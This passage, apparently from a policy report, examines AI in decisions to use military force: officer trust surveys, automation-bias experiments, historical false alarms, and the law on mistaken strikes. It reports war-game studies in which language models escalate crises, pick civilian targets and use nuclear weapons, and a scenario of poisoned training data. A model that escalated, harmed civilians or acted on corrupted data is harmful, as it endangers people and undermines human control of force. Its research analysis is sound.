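| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | About +0.05 |
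| Platform | Ground or space instead of air | No clear effect |
| Other users | Adversaries, allies or partners | No clear effect |

The ninth attribute, the number of soldiers the technology saved, also raised trust once it reached about 200. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, moving average trust by more than one step on the five-step scale. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, which fits many of their written comments better than their ratings. Average trust was 0.59, slightly above neutral, even for fully autonomous systems, and it fell to 0.47 only for technologies that killed the most civilians.

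Officers did not trust AI more when China or Russia also had it, which is some evidence against the fear that competition will push armed forces into relying on it. But a state can hurry to adopt a system that its own officers distrust, so a race to adopt AI is still possible.

The survey may reveal little about strategic decisions. Every description began with a large war already under way, in which the US Army uses a new technology against an equally strong adversary, so no respondent had to advise a president on whether to fight. In 2024 Lushenko presented the survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. The 2026 article extends it to strategy, arguing that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level. It suggests that scholars who disagree could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Such tests seem necessary, because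 an officer who wants a precise weapon might judge a forecast of an adversary's intentions by quite different standards. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey also did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in officer training programmes across the United States took a similar follow-up survey. Lushenko found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did, which complicates the idea that military training makes people wary of it. The cadets were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets had looked cautious compared with the public, so how wary young officers seem depends partly on whom they are compared with and on whether researchers ask for their opinions or observe their choices.

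### Does time pressure make people defer?

The aircraft experiment comes closest to an answer, but it does not isolate the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. However, the time limit and the visibility of the aircraft both varied with difficulty, and the harder rounds always came last, when participants might have been tired or bored. When one of the identifying features was completely hidden, more time would not have revealed it, so relying on the adviser was sensible. Both time limits were also very short, at under a minute.

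Horowitz and Kahn regarded the effect of time pressure as well established by earlier research, so they did not set out to test it. They also note that experiments on automation bias have rarely dealt with military uses. The published accounts of the Israeli and war college studies mention no comparison between short and long reviews, or between light and heavy workloads. The military experiments therefore do not show whether an officer with 86 seconds per target approves more bad targets than one with 29 minutes.

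A direct test would show people the same pictures and advice but give some ten seconds, others one minute and others ten minutes. Half of each group could also consult a source outside the system. Researchers could then see whether extra time helps people without an outside source.

Other experiments suggest that people's uncertainty strongly affects whether they follow machine advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether simulated targets were enemy combatants or civilians, and a robot disagreed with them at random. About two-thirds let the robot change their minds, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and it could be wrong. By contrast, in experiments for the Australian Army Research Centre on battlefield choices with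 image-recognition software, the AI's input made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough in what they could see not to rely on the AI, and caution against assuming the same would happen on real battlefields.

These results could be explained by people ignoring software when they can see the answer themselves and relying on it when they cannot. The harder aircraft rounds also fit this explanation. The experiments differ too much to prove it, but if it is right, ministers might rely on software when deciding whether to use force, since they cannot tell from a picture whether a neighbour intends to invade. The Israeli study suggests the opposite, because it found the most distrust where the potential harm was greatest, and few decisions could do more harm than starting a war. No experiment has yet combined deep uncertainty with stakes that high,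 so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

### Sceptical people can still approve

The Israeli study contradicts the common claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines. Shereshevsky rightly complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this claim without evidence until it has almost become conventional wisdom. But people can rubber-stamp a machine's advice without trusting it at all. An officer who doubts the software may still approve its targets if superiors count approvals and more targets are waiting.

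American Patriot missile crews behaved somewhat like this in the 2003 Iraq war. They shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts that the operators followed the system's threat classification although they had noticed errors in some of its displays. Horowitz and Kahn blame these accidents partly on an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default. Kahn and colleagues note more generally that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and a test of individual bias would not detect it.

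Experiments mostly remove this kind of pressure. Participants have no superior waiting for an answer, and they know that researchers will study their choices, which may make them more careful. In the aircraft task, participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the picture when the officer looks, so the officer may never form an independent view. These conditions probably make people in experiments more resistant to machine advice than they would be at work.

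The evidence that people rubber-stamp machine advice in war is largely anonymous testimony, and the experiments give good reason not to treat rubber-stamping as human nature. A more defensible worry is that organisations can get quick approvals even from sceptical staff.

Scepticism may not reduce the number of strikes either. Shereshevsky considers the volume of targets a more profound risk than deference, and illustrates it by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If sceptical reviewers rejected nine out of ten of the AI system's 18,250 targets a year, about 1,800 would remain, 18 times as many as the human-led process finds.

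### Months of use and a cabinet's deliberation

None of the aircraft experiments lasted long enough for trust to develop. Participants saw ten aircraft, received no feedback after the practice rounds and got advice that was wrong half the time. People at work use software for months, and it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Users may therefore be less prepared for a rare failure after a long run of good advice.

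Short experiments are badly suited to testing whether a long run of success makes people complacent. If the AI had been right 99% of the time, the easier rounds at West Point would have contained about five wrong recommendations across all 236 cadets, far too few to analyse. Researchers must raise the error rate to get enough data, which removes the long run of success. Experience can also reduce trust. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial confidence in AI declined as they saw it fail.

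*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 American military cadets for three months as they worked with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a simulated command centre. The cadets were randomly assigned an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. At the end, they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. About 48% of the cadets changed their answer after this advice, and the share was almost the same for robot and human assistants.

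The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more people would die in total. Of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time, 28 moved again, 16 of them back to their original answer. Because the dilemma had no correct solution, these shifts show influence, not automation bias. The study also had no group that met the assistant only at the end, so it can't show that the three months made any difference. Still, the second shift suggests that the most recent advice can outweigh what people heard before, and a leader who consults a system last might be influenced in the same way.

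A cabinet also decides as a group. If five ministers voted independently and each had an 8.3% chance of accepting a false warning, the same as the cadets' chance of following wrong advice, a majority would accept it about once in 200 times. If the other four followed the first to speak, the chance would be 8.3%. Real cabinets fall between these two cases, and Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others trust it. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, which could show whether discussion corrects a machine's error or spreads it.

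Participants in all these experiments knew whether their adviser was a person or a program, and the Israeli personnel were warier of the program. A minister who hears a program's output from a general or an intelligence chief may not know that it came from a machine, and so may have no reason to be wary.

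## Past crises and war games: short warning times and escalation

People in experiments know that their answers will not start a war. A few officers and leaders have had to judge warnings when their decisions could have started one, and those decisions are the closest real evidence on how machines, time and judgement interact before a war. None of them used software that learns from data, so these cases apply to AI only by analogy.

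### Five missiles, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was running the bunker near Moscow that would receive the first warning of a missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as very tense, with the United States planning to station new missiles in Europe in answer to Soviet ones. Soviet forces had also shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The warning system, Oko, used satellites to detect the heat of American rocket engines. It reported one launch and then four more, and Petrov later recalled that it gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

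Real missiles would have landed in less than half an hour. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was genuine, and he decided within about five minutes. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense. Soviet ground radars also showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because they would not have picked up real missiles until minutes after the satellites did, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains.

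Petrov also knew the warning system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs, and says the system entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The false alarm occurred because a satellite registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket engines.

Petrov would have gained nothing from a faster alarm, but another ten minutes or so would have helped him a great deal, because by then radar would have shown whether warheads were coming. He called the alarm false before he could have that confirmation, and he admitted that he was partly guessing. His best argument, that the system showed too few launches for a real attack, depended on the kind of fault. If the sunlight had produced 200 false launches, the number would have matched what his briefings had taught him to expect.

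The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that people credit Petrov's decision with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. That may be too generous, because the Soviet Union had organised its forces to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, and other officials would have examined the warning before anyone launched.

### Thirteen days and a few minutes, 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a camera on an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October. Analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. Several of them first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader agreed to remove the missiles. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisory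 committee last 43 hours.

Kennedy said after the Cuban missile crisis that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours. This is a participant's own judgement, but evidence for the value of time is rarely more direct. Faster image analysis would have saved a day at most. The larger delay came earlier, when American officials kept the U-2s away from western Cuba for about five weeks because they feared losing one. Software could not have shortened that delay, because the photographs had not been taken.

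The photographs also left out much of what Kennedy needed to know, including the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had ready to use against an invasion. Americans learned of these weapons only decades later. A quick and accurate count of missile sites could have made an invasion look safer than it was.

On 27 October, while Kennedy's committee was still deliberating, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew could hear the explosions but had no way to tell whether they were signals or an attack. They had been out of touch with Moscow, the heat on board was extreme, and the batteries were running low. Washington had sent Moscow a description of its signals three days earlier, but the crew apparently never received it.

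By one officer's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans describe the events differently, and some doubt that Savitsky ever gave the order. In every version, the crew had only minutes, though receiving the missing message would have helped them more than extra time would have.

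The president had thirteen days to deliberate, but that gave Savitsky no extra time. A tool that gives a cabinet longer to deliberate does not help an officer who must decide alone, and that officer can start the war the cabinet is trying to avoid.

### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had learned less than four minutes before firing that the aircraft might be a threat.

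Recordings from the ship's combat system, Aegis, show that it measured the airliner climbing steadily and received a civilian transponder code from it, but crew members told Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas. Writers often say that the crew overrode a computer that had correctly identified the airliner, which goes slightly too far because Aegis did not label the aircraft as civilian.

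The crew had other information, most of which misled them. A sailor checked a list of airline flights and missed this one, which had left late. The crew sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and took the silence as a bad sign. Officers on a nearby frigate, the Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

Aegis already delivered the correct altitude within seconds, so faster computing would have changed nothing. A better display might have helped, because the screens did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, and operators had to compare one reading with the next in the middle of a battle. More time would have helped only up to a point, since every extra minute brought the aircraft about six nautical miles closer, and Rogers had already let it come to within about ten.

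This was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew had good data from a machine and believed one another instead. Software that displayed "probably an airliner" on the captain's screen, with the reasons, could well have saved those 290 people. Many Iranians believed the United States had shot the aircraft down on purpose, and an accident that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack can widen a conflict even when both governments want to contain it.

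### The nuclear decision window, minute by minute

Petrov's alarm was the first step in a procedure that can end with a head of government deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The table gives a timeline for an attack by land-based missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive, assuming the state under attack wants to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed. The true timings are secret and vary by country, so the figures are only illustrative.

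| Minutes after launch | What happens | What software could save |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Officers check the sensors and judge whether the attack is real | Perhaps two minutes |
| 4–8 | Staff reach the leader and advisers, then describe the attack and the options | Perhaps one minute |
| 8–22 | The leader consults and decides | Nothing directly |
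| About 15 | Ground radars begin to see the warheads | Nothing, because this depends on the missiles' path |
| 22–30 | Crews verify the order and launch before the warheads land | Very little |

The leader has 14 minutes to decide, from minute 8 to minute 22. Software that saves three minutes on assessment and briefing would usefully extend this to 17, but the added minutes all come before minute 15, when the radars can first confirm or contradict the satellites. The leader would still have only seven minutes to weigh both kinds of evidence. An earlier briefing could even do harm if the leader feels ready to decide at minute 10 and does not wait for the radar evidence.

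A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast may arrive in only 12 minutes. If verifying and launching still took eight minutes, the leader would have to decide by minute 4, but the briefing would not end until minute 8. Saving three minutes would end the briefing at minute 5, still too late.

These deadlines apply only to a state that is determined to launch before the incoming warheads land. A government confident that its submarines would survive can wait until it knows whether it has been attacked.

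Software could shorten the assessment step most, but that step has also stopped false alarms. In June 1980 a faulty computer component made American displays show a large incoming attack. Officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and they stood the forces down. A program that merges all the sensor data into a single assessment could save two minutes by removing that comparison. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that people cannot be certain an AI system's assessment is right when they do not know how the system reached it.

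Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control of nuclear use, so software is more likely to shape the briefing than to give the order. Erskine and Miller note that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, but they fear that in practice the president could endorse software output that nobody in the room understands or can check.

### Zala on AI in early warning

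Assaad and Williams draw on Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international politics, for the concern that software could change how long leaders have to weigh evidence before using force. Zala argues that states should judge each use of AI in nuclear systems separately rather than exclude AI altogether. He thinks those judgments should take into account the growing number of non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces, such as precise conventional missiles and anti-submarine systems.

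On this view, AI in early warning could make a crisis safer. If software detects signs of an attack sooner, or rules out a false alarm with more confidence, a leader has less reason to act on a first ambiguous signal. The same pattern recognition makes a crisis more dangerous if a state uses it to hunt an adversary's submarines. Any assessment of AI in a bunker like Petrov's must therefore consider what both states use AI for elsewhere.

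The argument is sound but incomplete, because the gain in early warning depends on accuracy. Chatham House warns that a false alarm from an AI model could raise the risk of war. There have been no real nuclear missile attacks to train such a model on, so developers have to use test launches, space launches and simulations. A modern program might well recognise the kind of sunlight that caused the false alarm of 1983, because that error is now famous, but the next fault will probably be one that its designers have not thought of.

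### RAND's game with thinking machines

War games let researchers study crises that have not happened. They can also change how officials think, though they cannot predict what a government will do. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation.

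In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a war game about deterrence with "thinking machines". Human players ran states whose forces relied heavily on AI and autonomous systems in a future conventional crisis in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which is worrying because those settings are a safety control. Assaad and Williams cite the game as finding that machines were poor at understanding human deterrence signals, which made escalation more likely.

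That finding should be treated cautiously because people, not a real AI, decided how the machines in the game would behave. The machines' failure to read signals therefore reflects what experts expected in 2020. The players' own behaviour is better evidence. They were free to keep people in charge of every weapon, but some gave up that control to look determined.

### Language models as heads of government

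Since 2024 researchers have been able to use real AI systems as players in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run simulated countries in games of eight countries each. Each model played ten 14-turn games from each of three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 games in all. The researchers scored every action by how far it escalated the conflict.

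All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which no ministry would choose as an adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The models are now outdated, and the study matters mainly because later researchers built on its method.

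*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used a similar design to measure legal and moral risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 0.90 times. Drinkall also scored each strike by the civilian deaths it would probably cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

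The targets concern how a war is fought, but the rise over time also matters for escalation. A planner who tested a model only on the first days of a crisis would underestimate how much harm it allows later.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 crises, over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and revealed this only to the side whose action had been replaced.

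News reports overstated the results. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95% of the games. In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or shows of force, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes it the same way. Actual use was still common. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These rates imply that at least one side used them in at least 16 of the 21 games.

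All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* rightly criticizes Payne for describing GPT-5.2 elsewhere as willing to go that far.

Nine of the games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use one of the six times it played without a deadline and all eight times it played with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

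Deadlines also made the models worse at prediction. In one game, after many turns of restraint from GPT-5.2, Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike. Assaad and Williams worry that software trained in peacetime will fail in a similar way.

In more than 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight options that ranged from a small concession to surrender. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Kennedy, by contrast, secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban crisis. An adviser that never suggests such a bargain would leave out one of the options that leaders most need.

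### One model, very different answers

Escalation in AI war games may come more from the rules of the game than from the model playing it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and were surprised that the players found peaceful ways out. Giving one side extra nuclear weapons made no difference. The players used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to the models' training text, which they think contains far more writing about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran their game only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

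Payne's games also rewarded victory, and each produced a winner. The AI simulations that RUSI describes usually ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, and nuclear use mostly stayed limited.

Two larger studies from August 2026 help to separate the effects of the model from those of the game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to advise states in 151 scenarios written by experts. With variations and five repeats of every question, it collected 380,560 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models make the last move in a board game against an unarmed opponent. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, retaliation was impossible, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Each model played 30 times in every combination of three situations and four languages.

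GPT-5.2 took part in both studies as well as in Payne's.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses for a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower through a long crisis | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | Win a board game with no risk of retaliation | 93–100% |

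The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable, but the results vary enormously. It makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 warlike or cautious without naming the task. A ministry would have to test a model in the exact form its staff will use, with the same instructions and documents.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the decision to launch. In Touchent's game, when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. An ally asking the same question in another language could therefore get the opposite advice. When the model was already winning, it launched 40% of the time in English. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which was unrelated to the conflict, raised that to 93%.

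A model can give different answers even to an identical question. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, its five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. An officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. This is at least easy to check, because repeating a question takes seconds.

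The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, far more often than they chose nuclear use. They chose one or the other in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference a bias because states have different nuclear policies.

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November, reports a small informal test of newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Newer models may be steadier in a crisis than GPT-5.2, but nobody has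 published a test large enough to tell.

### Crises that ended well and leaders who answer to no one

The historical cases are a biased sample. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it, so the record over-represents cases in which people judged correctly. If the world had been through ten close calls, each with a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, it would still have had about a 35% chance of avoiding war in all ten (0.9^10). Survival is therefore weak evidence that human judgement is reliable under such pressure.

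Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge Petrov's decision. His doubts look wise because there were no missiles. If there had been, the same reasoning would have left his superiors several minutes less to respond, and textbooks would describe him as an officer who ignored a working machine. A fair test of his method would count how often it dismissed real attacks and how often it accepted false alarms, but there have been too few alarms for that.

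The language-model games have been run many times, but a simulated leader has no generals who might refuse an order, no voters or courts to face afterwards, and no risk of dying in the war. Kennedy had to consider all of these. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) accordingly does not claim that its models behave as real leaders or states do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their 380,000 answers from models, but they cite an earlier study by Max Lamparth and others, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

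Language models can also serve as umpires. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model assumes that threats work, they will work in the game, and planners may mistake this for a finding about the world. Matlin argues that no such game should inform plans or policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to expose faults in AI advisers.

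The largest gap is in testing the arrangement governments propose, in which a model advises and a person decides. In the games of Rivera, Drinkall and Payne, the models chose the actions themselves, and in the two studies from August 2026 nobody acted on their advice. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers might push a worried president towards making one, or its advice might seem so rash that the president stops consulting it. Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research.

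## Law and official commitments: who answers for the decision, and by when

Unlike the simulated leaders in those games, a real head of government has to justify a war to other states, often to a legislature and occasionally to a court. The law sets out what some of them can demand and how soon. It hardly mentions software, so they can receive everything they are legally owed and still not know that software influenced the decision.

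### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans both the threat and the use of force. A state may still use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation, or with the consent of the territory's government. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, also requires the force to be necessary to deal with the attack and proportionate to it.

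A state that acts in self-defence must report this to the Security Council immediately. In practice, its ambassador sends a letter that describes the attack and claims the right to respond. The UN Charter does not specify what evidence the letter must contain. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) write that it is entirely unclear whether using AI in such a decision changes the reporting duty. Under the Charter's present wording it probably doesn't, so a state could report a strike based on a model's warning without mentioning the model.

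States disagree about whether they may strike before an attack begins. Many accept such a strike when the attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the dispute over the Caroline, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Taken literally, this test allows an early strike only when leaders have almost no time to check the warning.

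The American and British governments have favoured a looser test, which considers, among other things, whether waiting would lose the last good chance to stop the attack. This test can leave more time for review, but it also makes predictions more important. For example, a model's forecast of an 80% chance of invasion within two weeks would not show that the threat leaves no moment for deliberation, as the stricter test requires. Under the looser test, a government could cite that forecast and add that the enemy's launchers will soon disperse.

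### A report within 48 hours or a vote beforehand

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, over President Nixon's veto, to regain some of the control it had lost to presidents who acted first. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities and, without a declaration of war, must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. If Congress does not authorise the operation within 60 days of that report, or of the date it was due, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely.

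In the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, the 48-hour report was due by 2 March and the 60-day period ran until 1 May. American forces had struck all 13,000 targets in the White House's count by 8 April, more than three weeks before that period ended. The report comes early enough to matter, but it only has to cover the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. It need not describe the intelligence behind the decision or any software used. Committees can ask for more in closed session, but their members can only ask about a model if they know one was used.

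The 60-day limit is also hard to enforce. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and continued it past the deadline. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress can in practice stop a war only with a measure that the president can veto, so it usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, must approve armed missions abroad before deployment, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, troop numbers, duration and cost, but it does not have to list software or intelligence sources. Members who doubt a claim can question ministers before they vote. They can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and they can recall the troops later.

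In an emergency, the German government may act first and seek approval later. In 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled on a military evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote. It held that the government had to inform parliament but did not need its approval afterwards. A very fast decision can therefore be carried out without a parliamentary vote in Germany too.

| Body | When it becomes involved | What it receives | What it could learn about an AI input in time |
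|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | "Immediately" after a state acts in self-defence | A letter reporting the measures | Nothing, unless the state volunteers it |
| US Congress | Within 48 hours; then 60 days to authorise | Circumstances, authority, scope, duration | Whatever officials disclose in briefings |
| German Bundestag | Before a planned deployment | Purpose, area, legal basis, troops, duration, cost | Ministers' answers before the vote |
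| International Court of Justice | Usually years later, if both states accept its jurisdiction | Evidence from the two states | Nothing before the war |
| Public inquiry | Usually years later, if a government sets one up | Documents and testimony | Nothing before the war, perhaps a good deal afterwards |

Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war published its report in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion. If officials had consulted a language model in 2003, its supplier would have replaced it many times by 2016. Investigators could not have put the officials' questions to the same model unless somebody had kept a copy.

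### When a mistaken strike breaks the law

A state that mistakes someone for an attacker and fires has no armed attack to justify its use of force. In a brief for Erskine's policy report, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, concludes that an AI error in the resort to force will probably be an internationally wrongful act, meaning a breach for which the state owes reparation. The exceptions are an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, and circumstances that the law recognises as an excuse. A mistake is objectively reasonable if a careful state with the same information could have made it too.

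Deeks calls this area of law "nascent", and a stricter reading is possible. In its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice described the necessity requirement for self-defence as "strict and objective". On that reading, a false alarm is no defence, however careful the state was. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) adds a practical reason to look at effects instead of intentions: opaque software can make it impossible to establish what a state believed.

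State practice gives some support to the more lenient view. After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for an attack based on a factual mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. This is the closest precedent, but it left the question open. The two countries settled in 1996, more than seven years after the attack, before the International Court could rule, and the United States paid the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

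To test the standard, Deeks wrote three scenarios, which Erskine and Miller call the flawed, poisoned and competitive systems. All three involve armed robotic submarines that fire without a human decision, but Deeks would presumably apply the same standard to software that advises a person.

- **Flawed system.** The submarines mistake two foreign warships passing peacefully for an imminent attack and sink them. The state may escape responsibility if it trained and tested the submarines as a reasonable state would.
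- **Poisoned system.** Another state corrupts the training data, and the submarines fire on a cruise ship and a naval base belonging to a third country. If the corruption came before testing, the owner should probably have found it. If it came afterwards and security was reasonable, the owner might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. The state that corrupted the data may be responsible too if it could foresee that missiles would follow.
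- **Competitive system.** One state's submarines use sonar to study another's, which jam the signal. The first group fires warning shots, and the second sinks it. Deeks thinks both owners acted unreasonably, because such encounters are now foreseeable.

Deeks argues that a reasonable state would also demand very high confidence in the system, hire people to try to hack it, and test it against a rival system. If governments think that goes beyond what is reasonable, she wants them to adopt a higher "abundance of caution" standard. Under either standard, the owner of the flawed submarines would probably lose its excuse, because those tests should have revealed the fault. The state would also have to prove that it had been careful, and it might owe compensation even if it did so.

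Whether a mistaken strike counts as "reasonable" could depend heavily on whether the government had a second source. With the 99% accurate warning model described earlier, one alarm means only about a 9% chance of a real attack, because attacks are so rare. If a second system with the same error rates and entirely separate data also raises the alarm, the chance rises to about 91%. If the second system uses the same data as the first, the chance could stay close to 9%. A government that struck after the single alarm would struggle to defend its mistake as reasonable.

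Courts and other governments should judge the decision on what the state could have known at the time, so a short decision window helps its defence. But that defence is weaker if the state caused the shortage of time. A state already cannot plead *force majeure* if its own conduct brought about the situation. By analogy, a government that had arranged its forces so that nobody could check an alarm would have a poor case for pleading lack of time.

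### One false warning, five people

Imagine a human version of the flawed-system case. A government has bought software that watches the sea for signs of attack. Two warships from a neighbouring state pass through its waters on their way to an exercise, and the software reports a 92% chance that they are about to launch missiles. Eleven minutes later the head of government orders a strike, and both ships sink. Five people or teams contributed:

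- The developer trained the model on very few examples of warships passing peacefully, and set it to alert easily because the customer feared missing an attack.
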